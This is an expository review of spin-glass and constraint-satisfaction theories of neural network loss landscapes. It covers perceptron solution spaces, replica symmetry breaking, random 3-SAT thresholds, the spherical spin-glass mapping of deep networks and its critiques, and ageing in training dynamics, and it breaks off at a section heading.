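# Spin-glass and constraint-satisfaction pictures of neural network loss landscapes

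## Training as satisfying constraints, and the physics the comparison uses

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights until the function gives the right answers on a set of examples. The loss is a single number that measures how wrong the answers are. Because it depends on all the weights, we can picture it as the height of a surface over a space with one dimension per weight. This surface is called the loss landscape, and training moves downhill on it by adjusting the weights to lower the loss.

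Since the 1980s, statistical physicists have studied loss landscapes with methods first developed for spin glasses, a class of disordered magnets. They later applied these methods to constraint satisfaction problems, in which many unknowns must satisfy many conditions, or constraints, at once. When training is treated as a problem of this kind, each training example is a constraint and the weights are the unknowns. *Statistical physics for artificial neural networks* (Pei, 2025) connects this comparison with the 2021 Nobel Prize in Physics, awarded partly to Giorgio Parisi for work on disordered systems, and the 2024 prize, awarded to John Hopfield and Geoffrey Hinton for work on neural networks.

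The physicists want to explain why training works as well as it does. In *From Spin Glass Theory to Optimization in High Dimensions*, Zecchina and Perrupato (2026) find it surprising that simple downhill methods, designed for convex (bowl-shaped) problems, succeed on landscapes that are far from convex. They are also surprised that the resulting weights tend to predict well on new data, because a network with more weights than examples could overfit, reproducing its training data but failing on other data.

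### Weights, loss and constraints

The simplest network worth studying is the perceptron, a single artificial neuron. It takes an input of $N$ numbers $\xi_1,\dots,\xi_N$, multiplies each by its own weight, and outputs the sign of the sum:

$$\hat y=\mathrm{sign}\Big(\frac{1}{\sqrt N}\sum_{i=1}^N w_i\,\xi_i\Big).$$

A deep network stacks layers of such neurons, usually with a smoother function in place of the sign.

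The training error is the fraction of training examples that the network gets wrong. The test error, which physicists usually call the generalisation error, is the probability of a wrong answer on a fresh input from the same source. The training error itself is a poor guide for a downhill walk because it is a count, and a small change in the weights usually leaves a count exactly where it was. Practitioners therefore use a loss that varies smoothly and apply gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the weights a small step in the direction of steepest descent:

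$$w(t+1)=w(t)-\gamma\,\nabla L(w(t)),$$

where $\gamma$ sets the size of the step. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the slope from a small random batch of examples at each step. That saves computation and also adds noise. The noise can shake the weights out of a local minimum, a point lower than its surroundings but perhaps not the lowest overall, and *Statistical Physics of Deep Neural Networks* (2025), a doctoral thesis, gives this as the reason why people often prefer SGD to the plain version.

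To turn training into constraint satisfaction, write down what a perfect score requires. In classification with labels $y=\pm1$, the weighted sum must have the same sign as the label on each of the $P$ examples:

$$y^\mu\,\frac{w\cdot\xi^\mu}{\sqrt N}\ \ge\ \kappa\quad\text{for each example }\mu,$$

where $w\cdot\xi^\mu$ is the weighted sum of the numbers in input $\mu$, and $\kappa=0$. A positive $\kappa$, the margin, asks for a correct answer with room to spare, so that a little noise in the input does not flip it. Malatesta (2023), in *High-dimensional manifold of solutions in neural networks*, also treats negative margins, under which some wrong answers count as satisfied. In regression, where the network has to output a particular number, each constraint is an equation, $f_w(\xi^\mu)=y^\mu$.

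Urbani (2024), in *Statistical physics of complex systems*, puts inequalities and equations into one scheme. Every constraint gets a gap $h_\mu(w)$, and the loss is a sum of penalties:

$$L(w)=\sum_{\mu=1}^{P}\ell\big(h_\mu(w)\big).$$

For an inequality $h_\mu\ge0$, the penalty is zero when the gap is non-negative and positive otherwise. For an equation $h_\mu=0$, it is zero only at $h_\mu=0$. In both cases, $L=0$ exactly when the weights satisfy every constraint, and such weights are called a solution. Any penalty that meets these conditions can be used. The choice changes the landscape and the path of gradient descent, but not the solutions. How hard the constraints are to satisfy depends mainly on the load $\alpha$, the number of constraints divided by the number of adjustable weights.

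An inequality constraint excludes part of the space of weights and leaves a set of solutions that still has volume, whereas an equation reduces the dimension of the set by one. Kamali and Urbani (2023), in *Dynamical mean field theory for confluent tissues models and beyond*, compare the solutions of a system of random nonlinear equations to the bottom of a canyon, along which the weights can move while the loss stays at zero. They equate the regime where solutions exist with over-parameterised regression, in which the network has more weights than it needs to fit the data.

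The translation is not exact for every loss. Cross-entropy, a standard loss for classification, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the right label. It stays positive even when every answer is correct, and approaches zero only as that probability approaches 1. With such a loss, one has to check the training error to tell whether the weights are a solution.

### An example on a circle

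With two weights one can draw the whole problem. Multiplying both weights by the same positive number does not change a perceptron's answers, so only the direction of the weight vector matters, and an angle $\theta$ on a circle describes it fully. Let the inputs be directions on the same circle, all with label $+1$. The perceptron answers $+1$ when $\theta$ lies within 90 degrees of the input, so each example keeps half of the circle and rules out the other half. (Taking all labels positive costs nothing: an input with label $-1$ imposes the same constraint as the opposite input with label $+1$.)

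| Input added | Weights that it allows | Weights that satisfy all inputs so far |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | −90° to 90° | −90° to 90° |
| 60° | −30° to 150° | −30° to 90° |
| 120° | 30° to 210° | 30° to 90° |
| 240° | 150° to 330° | none |

Malatesta describes the same process on a sphere in $N$ dimensions. Each example rules out half of the sphere, and the solutions are the points that no example rules out. This set shrinks as examples are added and may eventually become empty. The satisfiability threshold is the load above which a typical random problem has no solution.

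No weights satisfy the inputs at both 60 and 240 degrees, since the two point in opposite directions. Removing the input at 60 degrees would still leave no solution, because no weights satisfy the inputs at 0, 120 and 240 degrees together, although any two of these three have common solutions.

If we drop the fourth input, the three remaining labels could have come from a teacher, a fixed perceptron with its weights at 80 degrees. The teacher outputs $+1$ on all three inputs, so it is a solution, as is every other angle between 30 and 90 degrees. A trained network, the student, with its weights at 35 degrees has zero training error. But its output differs from the teacher's on inputs between −55 and −10 degrees and between 125 and 170 degrees, which together make up a quarter of the circle. If new inputs are distributed uniformly around the circle, the student's test error is 25%.

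Urbanczik (2002), in *Statistical Physics of Feedforward Neural Networks*, gives the general rule for perceptrons whose inputs have independent Gaussian components. With the teacher's weights $B$ and the student's weights $J$ both scaled to length 1,

$$\epsilon_g=\frac{1}{\pi}\arccos(B\cdot J),$$

which is the angle between student and teacher divided by 180 degrees. On the circle that is 45/180. A student at 75 degrees would err on fewer than 3% of new inputs, and its training loss is the same as that of the student at 35 degrees, namely zero. The student at 75 degrees is a good solution, one that also predicts well. The student at 35 degrees is a spurious solution, one that fits the data and predicts badly. The difference is a matter of degree, and nothing in the training loss reveals it.

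Training can also fail at a trap, a local minimum of the loss where the weights still violate some constraints. Even the circle can have traps, depending on the penalty. Suppose the gap for an input at angle $\varphi$ is $\cos(\theta-\varphi)$, and the penalty is half the square of the gap whenever the gap is negative. Between 210 and 270 degrees, the weights violate all three constraints, and the penalties add up to exactly 0.75 at every angle. Gradient descent that starts on this plateau never moves. If the penalty is instead the size of the violation, the constraints and solutions stay the same, but the plateau becomes a hill with its top at 240 degrees, and gradient descent runs down either side into the allowed arc.

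Papers use the word "spurious" for both failures. In *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness*, Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues (2026) use "spurious local minima" to mean traps. *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape* (2026) also uses "spurious minima" for traps, in this case points of positive loss where the training of a two-layer network stops. Other authors apply the word to spurious solutions, which are weights with zero training error and poor predictions. The two can be told apart by their training error, which is positive at a trap and zero at a spurious solution. A better optimiser may get past a trap, but a spurious solution has no training error left to reduce, so avoiding it takes more data or a training method that favours other solutions.

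### Spin glasses, overlaps and replicas

A spin glass is a magnetic material, such as copper with a little manganese scattered through it, in which the atomic magnets, or spins, interact in conflicting ways. Some pairs have lower energy when they point the same way, others when they point in opposite ways, depending on where the atoms happen to sit. David Sherrington and Scott Kirkpatrick proposed a simplified version in 1975. It has $N$ spins, each $s_i=+1$ or $-1$, every pair interacts, and the energy is

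$$E(s)=-\sum_{i<j}J_{ij}\,s_i\,s_j .$$

The couplings $J_{ij}$ are independent Gaussian random numbers with mean zero and variance $1/N$. They stay fixed while the spins change, and physicists call such fixed randomness quenched disorder.

Three spins are enough to produce frustration, meaning couplings that cannot all be satisfied at once. Let $J_{12}=J_{23}=+1$ and $J_{13}=-1$. Satisfying all three would require spin 1 to agree with spin 2, spin 2 to agree with spin 3, and spin 1 to disagree with spin 3, which is impossible. Six of the eight configurations leave exactly one pair unsatisfied, and these share the lowest energy, −1. If all three couplings were positive, only two configurations would have the lowest energy, all up and all down. The same kind of conflict arises for the inputs at 0, 120 and 240 degrees on the circle. In a large Sherrington-Kirkpatrick system, frustration produces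 a great many low-energy configurations that can differ from one another in a large share of their spins.

To measure how similar two configurations $a$ and $b$ are, physicists use the overlap

$$q_{ab}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N s_i^a\,s_i^b ,$$

which is 1 for identical configurations, 0 when they agree on half of the spins and −1 when they are opposite. The same formula with weights in place of spins compares two settings of a network.

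In training, the loss corresponds to the energy and the weights to the spins. Gabrié, Ganguli and colleagues (2023), in *Neural networks*, identify the quenched disorder with the data, which stay fixed while the weights change. Pei instead treats the neurons as the spins and the weights as the couplings. This mapping suits a network that recalls a stored memory, such as Hopfield's, where the weights are fixed and the neurons change state. Neither mapping by itself shows that a deep network's loss has the statistics of the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick energy, which is a much stronger claim and needs its own argument.

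The central quantity in these calculations is the partition function $Z$, a sum over configurations that gives more weight to those with lower energy. If the network can fit its data, then at zero temperature $Z$ is the volume of weight space that fits the data, or the number of solutions if the weights are discrete. Elizabeth Gardner first calculated this volume for the perceptron in the 1980s.

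$Z$ changes from one training set to the next, and its plain average is misleading. Urbanczik shows that with random labels the average fraction of weight space that survives $P$ examples is $2^{-P}$. This number is never zero, although above a certain load almost every training set leaves nothing at all. A few unusual training sets account for the whole average. The logarithm of $Z$ behaves much better: in a large system its value for a typical training set, per weight, is close to its average. So the quantity to compute is the average of $\ln Z$, and averaging a logarithm is hard. The replica method gets round this with the identity

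$$\langle\ln Z\rangle=\lim_{n\to0}\frac{\langle Z^n\rangle-1}{n}.$$

When $n$ is a whole number, $Z^n$ describes $n$ copies of the system, called replicas, which share the same disorder but have separate spins or weights. The average over the disorder is then manageable, and it depends on the replicas only through their overlaps. Physicists find the overlaps that dominate when $N$ is large, then continue the formula from whole numbers down to $n=0$ without proof that this step is valid. The method computes how many low-energy configurations a typical sample has and how similar two randomly picked ones usually are.

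To carry this out, one has to guess the pattern of overlaps. The simplest guess, replica symmetry, gives every pair of copies the same overlap $q$, as if all the relevant configurations formed one broad group. Sherrington and Kirkpatrick made this guess for their own model, and Urbani recounts that it led to a negative entropy at low temperature. That is impossible for discrete spins, because entropy is the logarithm of the number of configurations, which is at least one. Parisi found the right pattern around 1980, and mathematicians have since proved his solution correct.

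In Parisi's solution the overlaps take a range of values. The configurations split into many groups, with higher overlaps within a group than between groups. This splitting is called replica symmetry breaking. In the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model the groups are also nested, like branches of a family tree. Among any three groups, the two smallest mutual overlaps are equal.

Replica symmetry breaking describes the low-energy configurations as a whole, but an algorithm needs to reach only one of them, so symmetry breaking does not prove that a problem is hard. In the random equations that Kamali and Urbani studied, gradient descent still reaches zero loss beyond the point where replica symmetry breaks.

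### Random 3-SAT, and the difference between existing and being found

The standard example of a threshold in constraint satisfaction is random 3-SAT, a problem from logic. It has $N$ variables, each true or false, and $\alpha N$ constraints, called clauses, drawn at random. Each clause names three variables, some perhaps negated, and exactly one of the eight ways to set those three violates it. (In K-SAT a clause names $K$ variables.) The number of clauses per variable, $\alpha$, plays the role of the load.

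Zecchina and Perrupato review what physicists predicted for this problem with the cavity method, a relative of the replica method. At low $\alpha$ the problem is replica symmetric, and even a greedy search, which only makes changes that lower the number of violated clauses, finds a solution. Near $\alpha=3.92$ the solutions break up into exponentially many clusters. Above about $\alpha=4.267$ typical formulas are unsatisfiable. This value agrees with simulations, and mathematicians have proved the corresponding threshold formula for large $K$. The mean number of solutions, $2^N(7/8)^{\alpha N}$, is again misleading, because it grows exponentially with $N$ up to about $\alpha=5.19$, even though typical formulas have no solutions above 4.267.

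Between $\alpha=3.92$ and $\alpha=4.267$, solutions exist but are hard to reach. Clusters of solutions are far outnumbered by clusters of configurations that violate a few clauses and that no small change improves. Greedy searches usually end in the latter. The physicists who found this region named it the hard-SAT phase, which overstates the difficulty. An algorithm built on the same theory solved formulas with 100,000 variables up to about $\alpha=4.2$, by estimating how each variable behaves across the clusters and fixing the most strongly biased variables first. Picking a solution uniformly at random remains hard throughout the region.

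For large $K$, the best known algorithms find solutions only up to about $2^K\ln K/K$ clauses per variable, although solutions exist up to about $2^K\ln 2$. At $K=10$ these leading terms are roughly 236 and 710.

Urbani therefore distinguishes two transitions. The satisfiability threshold is the point beyond which no solutions exist, and it depends only on the constraints and the space of allowed weights. An algorithmic threshold is the point beyond which a given algorithm no longer finds solutions. It differs between algorithms and may lie far below the satisfiability threshold, but it cannot exceed it.

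The parity function is an example of the gap in neural networks. Its value depends on whether an odd number of bits in a hidden subset of the input equal 1. A network of modest size can compute parity exactly, so a solution exists. But Furman and colleagues explain that gradient descent cannot learn parities in a number of steps polynomial in the number of bits. Gaussian elimination can learn them quickly from noiseless examples, because each example is a linear equation in arithmetic modulo 2.

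Such failures may come from saddle points rather than traps. A saddle point is a place with zero slope from which some path leads down. Furman and colleagues studied tree tensor networks, which combine their inputs through a tree of multilinear maps and can also express parity. They proved that whenever such a network can represent the target, every local minimum that also has minimal norm is a global minimum. They identified saddle points as the obstacle, and for parity on $n$ bits they found some so flat that the order of the first Taylor term that lowers the loss grows in proportion to $n$. A proof that a landscape has no traps therefore does not show that training on it is fast.

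Algorithms that succeed need not find typical solutions. Gabrié and colleagues report that in simple non-convex networks, efficient algorithms end up in rare regions where many solutions lie close together, rather than at the most numerous solutions. Physicists measure this clustering with a quantity called local entropy. A related property of the overlaps between solutions, the overlap gap property, can rule out whole classes of algorithms.

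### Random labels and teachers

Everything so far also depends on where the labels come from. In what physicists call the storage problem, a coin toss decides each label. There is no rule to learn, so test error is not worth computing, and the question is how many examples the network can fit. Adding constraints can only make that harder. On the circle, the boundaries of $P$ inputs, no two of them on the same line through the centre, create $2P$ arcs, and each arc gives a different set of labels. So only $2P$ of the $2^P$ possible labelings have a solution. That is 6 out of 8 for three inputs, but 20 out of 1,024 for ten.

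When a teacher of the same form as the student generates the labels, the teacher's own weights are always a solution. The input at 240 degrees, which left no solutions when its label was $+1$, gets the label $-1$ from the teacher at 80 degrees, and every student on the arc from 30 to 90 degrees already satisfies it. Additional examples now give information about the teacher. An input at 150 degrees, which the teacher labels $+1$, shrinks the arc to 60 to 90 degrees. That removes the student at 35 degrees, and the worst test error among the remaining solutions falls from 28% to 11%. Urbanczik finds the same effect for perceptrons with many weights: once the load is large enough, every solution must have more than a certain overlap with the teacher. These results do not show whether training reaches a solution.

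The mathematics of the teacher setting is much simpler if the teacher's weights are drawn at random and the student is drawn at random from all the weights compatible with the examples. Teacher and student then have exactly the same distribution given the training set, which is known as the Nishimori condition. *Periodic Readout Induces a First-Order Generalization Transition in a Quantum Perceptron* (2026) uses the condition in this form. After the first three inputs on the circle, the teacher and the student are each equally likely to be anywhere between 30 and 90 degrees. Two random points on a 60-degree arc are 20 degrees apart on average, so the expected test error is 11%. Gabrié and colleagues note that the replica-symmetric guess is correct in this matched setting. With random labels, the guess is not guaranteed to be correct.

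Real data usually combine a rule with noise. Urbanczik treats this case with a teacher whose answers are sometimes corrupted. The student may then be unable to reach zero training error, and if the noise level were known, it would do better not to minimise the training error.

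## The deep network as a spherical spin glass

Choromanska, Henaff and colleagues (2014), in *The Loss Surfaces of Multilayer Networks*, argued that under certain assumptions the loss of a deep network has the statistics of a spin-glass energy. They wanted to explain why large networks reach nearly the same performance each time they are trained from different random weights, although their losses seem to have many local minima. Small networks had a reputation for being much less reliable.

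Their comparison uses the spherical p-spin glass. It differs from the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model in two ways. The spins are real numbers, with only the sum of their squares fixed at $\sum_i s_i^2=N$, and they interact in groups of $p$ instead of in pairs:

$$E(s)=N^{-(p-1)/2}\sum_{i_1,\dots,i_p}J_{i_1\dots i_p}\,s_{i_1}\cdots s_{i_p}.$$

Each index runs from 1 to $N$, and the couplings $J$ are independent Gaussian random numbers with mean zero and variance 1.

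### From paths through the network to random couplings

Choromanska and colleagues start from a network with $H-1$ hidden layers and one output, which sorts inputs into two classes. Its neurons are rectified linear units (ReLUs): each passes on its weighted sum if the sum is positive and outputs zero otherwise. On a given input, then, every neuron either transmits or is silent, and the output is a sum over all paths that lead from an input to the output:

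$$Y=c\sum_{i=1}^{n_0}\sum_{j=1}^{\gamma}X_{ij}\,A_{ij}\prod_{k=1}^{H}w_{ij}^{(k)}.$$

Here $c$ is a constant, $i$ runs over the $n_0$ inputs, and $j$ runs over the $\gamma$ paths from each input. $X_{ij}$ is the value of the input where the path starts, and $A_{ij}$ is 1 if every neuron on the path transmits and 0 if not. The product is over the $H$ weights along the path. A network with 100 inputs, 25 hidden neurons and one output has 2,500 paths with two weights each.

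This formula is exact. It resembles the spin-glass energy because both are sums of products, with a coefficient on each product. Several assumptions remove the remaining differences.

The first assumption is that every path has its own independent Gaussian input value. In the small network just described, each input starts 25 paths and gives all of them the same value, so this replaces 100 numbers with 2,500 independent ones. It discards the dependence between paths that share an input, along with any structure in the data, such as the similarity of neighbouring pixels in an image.

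Next, Choromanska and colleagues assume that each path is active with the same probability $\rho$, independently of the inputs, and average over this randomness, which replaces $A_{ij}$ with the constant $\rho$. In a real ReLU network, the inputs and weights together determine which neurons transmit. This is the network's only source of nonlinearity, so after the averaging the output is linear in the inputs.

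The third step simplifies the weights. Let $\Lambda$ be the $H$-th root of the number of paths. Choromanska and colleagues assume that $\Lambda$ distinct values can replace all the weights, and that every ordered product of $H$ of these values occurs about equally often among the paths. They support the first assumption with earlier studies that found up to 95% of a network's weights to be redundant. In the small network, $\Lambda=\sqrt{2500}=50$, so 50 values replace 2,525 weights. The second assumption ignores the division into layers. A real path takes exactly one weight from each layer, so it never multiplies two weights from the same layer or a weight by itself, whereas the spin-glass energy includes all such products.

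The spherical spin-glass model also fixes the sum of the squared weights, which puts the weights on a sphere. In a real network, the weights can grow or shrink during training, and larger weights can make its outputs larger.

The last step removes the labels. For the absolute loss $|Y_t-Y|$, Choromanska and colleagues set the label $Y_t$ to $+S$ or $-S$, where $S$ is the largest output that the simplified network can produce. Since the output never exceeds $S$, the loss is simply $S-Y$ or $S+Y$. For the hinge loss, $\max(0,1-Y_tY)$, they replace the maximum by one more independent coin toss. In both cases the random output is as likely to be positive as negative, so the sign of the label makes no difference to the statistics. Apart from constants, what remains is

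$$L(w)=\frac{1}{\Lambda^{(H-1)/2}}\sum_{i_1,\dots,i_H=1}^{\Lambda}X_{i_1\dots i_H}\,w_{i_1}\cdots w_{i_H},\qquad \frac1\Lambda\sum_{i=1}^{\Lambda}w_i^2=1,$$

the energy of a spherical spin glass with $\Lambda$ spins and $p=H$. The input values have become the couplings.

The load also drops out of the model. The formula describes the loss on one random input, and adding the terms for further independent inputs gives another Gaussian function of the same form. The number of examples therefore affects the scale of the landscape but not its shape. Such a theory no longer contains separate constraints, so it cannot predict when weights that satisfy all of them exist.

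### Counting critical points

A critical point is a place where the slope is zero. Its index is the number of independent directions in which the surface curves downwards, which is zero at a local minimum and one or more at a saddle point. In *Random Matrices and complexity of Spin Glasses* (2010), Auffinger, Ben Arous and Černý calculated the average number of critical points of the spherical p-spin glass at each energy and index.

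They used the Kac-Rice formula, which is easiest to understand in one dimension. To count the places where a function $g$ crosses zero, one can integrate

$$\int\delta\big(g(x)\big)\,|g'(x)|\,dx,$$

where $\delta$ is an infinitely narrow spike with area 1 at zero. A crossing with slope $g'$ contributes an area of $1/|g'|$ from the spike, and the factor $|g'|$ corrects this to exactly 1. For critical points, $g$ becomes the gradient of the energy and $|g'|$ the absolute determinant of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. Averaging over the couplings then gives the mean number of critical points, and restricting the integral to a certain energy or index gives the mean number of that kind.

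The average is normally out of reach because it involves the determinant of a huge random matrix. In the spherical spin glass, however, the Hessian at a critical point with energy $uN$ is a symmetric matrix of independent Gaussian entries plus a multiple of the identity. The eigenvalues of such a matrix, which measure the curvature in different directions, follow a semicircular distribution. Its half-width is always $2\sqrt{p(p-1)}$, and its centre lies at $-pu$, so at lower energies the whole semicircle moves upwards. Its lower edge reaches zero at the threshold energy

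$$u=-E_\infty=-2\sqrt{\frac{p-1}{p}},$$

which is −1.633 for $p=3$. Above the threshold, a typical critical point has a positive fraction of its directions curving down. Below it, a typical critical point is a minimum.

For $p=3$, the mean number of critical points grows as $2^{N/2}$, while the mean number of minima grows only as about $e^{0.013N}$. With 1,000 spins, these leading terms give roughly $10^{150}$ critical points and 560,000 minima.

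The low critical points form layers. For each index $k$ there is an energy per spin $-E_k$ below which critical points of index $k$ or higher are exponentially unlikely. Nothing lies below the ground state energy $-E_0$. Between $-E_0$ and $-E_1$ there are only minima, between $-E_1$ and $-E_2$ there are minima and saddle points of index 1, and so on. The boundaries get closer together as they approach $-E_\infty$. The layers also set a minimum barrier height, because the system has to pass a saddle point to get from the ground state to another minimum, and its total energy must therefore rise by at least $N(E_0-E_1)$.

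These results concern averages, but *The number of saddles of the spherical p-spin model* (2020) proves that in this model the typical number of saddle points with a given index grows at the same exponential rate as the average number, wherever both rates are positive. The proof requires the mean square of the count, and therefore a count of pairs of critical points. *Geometry of spherical spin glasses* (2026) explains how to calculate this with a second use of the Kac-Rice formula, which involves two random matrices whose correlation depends on the overlap between the two points.

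For $p=3$, Sagun, Güney and colleagues (2014), in *Explorations on High Dimensional Landscapes*, put the ground state energy at −1.657 per spin. The threshold, at −1.633, is 1.4% higher. Choromanska and colleagues conclude that gradient descent on a large network passes the high saddle points and stops in the narrow band between these two energies, close to its upper edge. They expect the chance of ending at a much worse minimum to fall exponentially with the size of the network. Moving further down inside the band would take exponentially long and gain little.

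### Experiments on spin glasses and on MNIST

Gradient descent on the spin glass itself behaves as the theory predicts. Choromanska and colleagues ran stochastic gradient descent from 1,000 random starts for sizes between 25 and 500 spins. In small systems, descent often stopped at poor minima, but as the size increased, the final energies gathered around $-E_\infty$. Sagun and colleagues ran ordinary gradient descent 5,000 times at each size for $p=3$, stopping when the gradient was almost zero. At large sizes, the final energies lay in a narrow band just above −1.633.

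To compare the spin glass with networks, Choromanska and colleagues used MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits, shrunk to 10 by 10 pixels. They trained 1,000 networks with one hidden layer at each of five sizes, from 25 to 500 hidden neurons, for 200 passes through the data. The spread of the test losses, rescaled to compensate for their different averages, decreased as the networks grew. When training ended for the smaller networks, only about 1% of the eigenvalues of the Hessian were negative, so the networks had not stopped at high saddle points. The correlation between training loss and test loss fell from 0.76 with 25 hidden neurons to 0.41 with 500. Choromanska and colleagues take this as a sign that searching for the lowest training loss is of little use for predicting new data.

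This experiment used networks with one hidden layer, which correspond to $p=2$, the one case in which the spin glass does not have exponentially many critical points. For $p=2$ the energy is a quadratic form, and Auffinger and colleagues note that its $2N$ critical points are the eigenvectors of a random matrix, each taken with both signs. Only the two that belong to the lowest eigenvalue are minima, and both are global. The band has no width, because $E_0$ and $E_\infty$ are both $\sqrt2$. So the layered band cannot explain why the spread of the losses narrowed, and a landscape without any traps could produce the same narrowing.

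Sagun and colleagues used two hidden layers, which corresponds to $p=3$. They first trained a teacher network with 500 and 300 hidden neurons on half of the MNIST training images. It made 211 errors on the 10,000 test images. They then trained student networks of four sizes on the other half, using the teacher's probabilities for the ten digits as labels. The final training loss was 0.0183 for students with two layers of 50 neurons, 0.0170 for students of the teacher's size, and 0.0168 for students with two layers of 1,200. The average number of test errors fell from 326 to 257, and its standard deviation from 11.3 to 5.2.

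Since a student at least as large as the teacher can copy it exactly, Sagun and colleagues took the lowest possible loss to be zero and conjectured that the students had stopped at a floor like the one in the spin glass. But the only loss function they name is cross-entropy. When the labels are probabilities, cross-entropy cannot fall below the average entropy of the labels, which is positive unless the teacher assigns probability 1 to a single class for every image. If they also used cross-entropy for the students, even a perfect copy of the teacher would have had a positive loss, and the students' floor may be the lowest possible value. Another of their experiments supports this reading, because networks of the teacher's size trained on the ordinary MNIST labels reached training losses of about 0.00014, less than a hundredth of the students' floor.

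That second experiment compared plain gradient descent with its stochastic version. The two reached similar training costs in the same number of steps, so noise was not needed to get over barriers. The noise did improve prediction. With 500 and 300 hidden neurons, the stochastic version averaged 174 test errors, compared with 194 for the plain version.

### Objections to the mapping

Choromanska and colleagues acknowledged that the connection relies on "a number of possibly unrealistic assumptions". In a note for the 2015 Conference on Learning Theory, they named two of these assumptions, that paths do not share inputs and that a path's activity does not depend on the input. They posed removing such assumptions as an open problem. Sagun and colleagues denied that spin glasses and deep networks are directly equivalent, and suggested that both may be cases of a more general phenomenon.

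Some later accounts omit these qualifications. Pei, for example, says that the loss of this network is mathematically equivalent to a spin-glass energy once the weights satisfy the spherical constraint. That constraint is the least significant of the assumptions, and the equivalence fails without the independence of inputs and paths.

Kawaguchi (2016), in *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima*, pointed out that the reduced loss contains neither the labels nor the nonlinearity, so each setting of the weights gets the same loss whatever the correct answers are. He then kept only the assumptions about path activity, restored the data and the labels, and used a squared loss. Averaging over the activity turns the ReLU network into a deep linear network, in which each layer only multiplies its input by a matrix. For such networks he proved, under mild conditions on the data, that every local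 minimum is a global minimum. The exponentially many minima of the spin glass must therefore come from the assumptions he dropped or from the different loss.

Kawaguchi's own result treats nonlinearity no more realistically, and it does not imply that training is easy. With two or more hidden layers, his networks have saddle points where no direction has negative curvature, so an algorithm that uses only slope and curvature cannot find a direction that lowers the loss.

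In *The Loss Surfaces of Neural Networks with General Activation Functions*, Baskerville, Keating and colleagues (2020) extended the mapping beyond ReLUs and counted the critical points again with a different method. They still describe the original argument's assumptions about the network and its data as very strong.

The spin-glass picture conflicts most directly with experiment over the final loss. In the version with the absolute loss, the ground state of the spin glass corresponds to zero loss, and random weights to a loss of about $S$. For $p=3$, descent would stall at 1.4% of $S$ for an exponentially long time. Real networks that are large enough for their data instead fit every training example, and their loss keeps falling towards zero.

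### Ageing in glasses and in training

Glasses slow down in a characteristic way, so researchers can compare networks with glasses by looking for this slowdown in training, as well as by final loss. This test does not assume any formula for the landscape. Physicists prepare a glass by a quench, a sudden cooling from a high temperature. Training resembles a quench to low temperature because it starts from random weights and then moves mostly downhill.

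After a quench, physicists measure how far the system moves between a waiting time $t_w$ and a later time $t_w+t$. For a network with $M$ weights, this mean-square displacement is

$$\Delta(t_w,t_w+t)=\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M}\big(w_i(t_w+t)-w_i(t_w)\big)^2 .$$

In equilibrium, the displacement depends only on the time difference $t$. In a glass, it also depends on the waiting time $t_w$. A system that has been relaxing for longer takes longer to move a given distance, which is called ageing. In the spherical 3-spin glass, the displacement first rises to a plateau because the spins can explore only a small region. This rise is the same for every $t_w$, but the displacement leaves the plateau later when $t_w$ is longer.

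The dynamics in this model slow because, as the energy falls, fewer directions lead down and the remaining ones become almost flat. The slowing does not come from climbing over barriers, which would take a time exponential in $N$.

Baity-Jesi and colleagues (2018), in *Comparing Dynamics*, made these measurements on four kinds of network: one with a single very wide hidden layer, a small fully connected one, a small convolutional one, and ResNet18, a deep image classifier with about 20 million weights. They trained the networks with stochastic gradient descent on MNIST and on the photograph collections CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, in most cases continuing long after training accuracy reached 100%.

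Training went through three stages. At first the loss hardly changed. It then fell roughly in proportion to the logarithm of time, and during this stage the networks aged. Once the loss was close to zero, the ageing stopped. The weights kept moving, but their displacement depended on the waiting time only through the strength of the gradient noise. When Baity-Jesi and colleagues divided the displacement by that strength, the curves for different waiting times coincided, as they do for a particle diffusing at random. They could not train ResNet18 long enough to see this last stage clearly.

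The 3-spin glass, by contrast, keeps ageing at a positive distance from its ground state. The networks' displacement also had no plateau. The network with the wide hidden layer aged like the others, even though it is similar to one whose barriers provably vanish when the layer is wide enough. Ageing by itself is therefore weak evidence for a rugged landscape, since nearly flat directions are enough to cause it.

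Baity-Jesi and colleagues suspected that the excess of weights was responsible, so they cut the wide hidden layer from 10,000 neurons to 10. On CIFAR-10, the loss of this under-parameterised network levelled off above zero. Its displacement curves now looked like those of a glass. They followed a common curve at short times and left it later when the waiting time was longer. The researchers conjectured a phase transition between an easy phase, in which large networks diffuse along flat directions at the bottom of the landscape, and a hard phase, in which small networks get stuck in a rough landscape.

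The experiment shows glassy behaviour in one small network, but it does not locate the transition or show that it is sharp. The result fits the constraint picture better than it fits the spin-glass mapping, because whether training looks glassy depends on the number of weights relative to the amount of data, and the reduced loss of Choromanska and colleagues does not include this ratio. A later section covers the search for the fitting threshold of deep networks.

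Some newer work applies spin-glass measurements to networks without treating the weights as spins. In *A Spin Glass Characterization of Neural Networks*, Li (2025) takes a trained network, makes its connections symmetric, and treats its neurons as spins with values $+1$ or $-1$. Li then simulates 1,000 copies at each temperature and averages the size of the overlaps between them. The main test used networks with three layers of 256 neurons, trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. At low temperatures the trained networks had much larger overlaps than random ones. The difference was smaller with few training images, and with corrupted labels large overlaps persisted to higher temperatures.

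Li also found that the overlaps began to rise only after the loss and the test accuracy had levelled off. Between steps 792 and 3,168 of training, the overlaps changed considerably while the loss stayed near 0.00015 and the accuracy above 99.9%. He connects this with grokking, in which a network's predictions improve long after it has fitted its training data. His networks showed no such improvement, and their accuracy was already so high that they had almost no room for one. The overlaps describe patterns of neuron activity in a network whose weights are fixed. They do not test whether grokking is the slow relaxation of a glass, and they give no direct information about the loss landscape.

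Ascárate, Lebrat and colleagues (2026), in *High-Dimensional Latents Should Be Diagnosed Through Phase Structure*, again change what the spins represent. They apply overlaps to the compressed codes that autoencoders, networks trained to reconstruct their inputs, produce for each image.

### Where descent ends in spherical spin glasses

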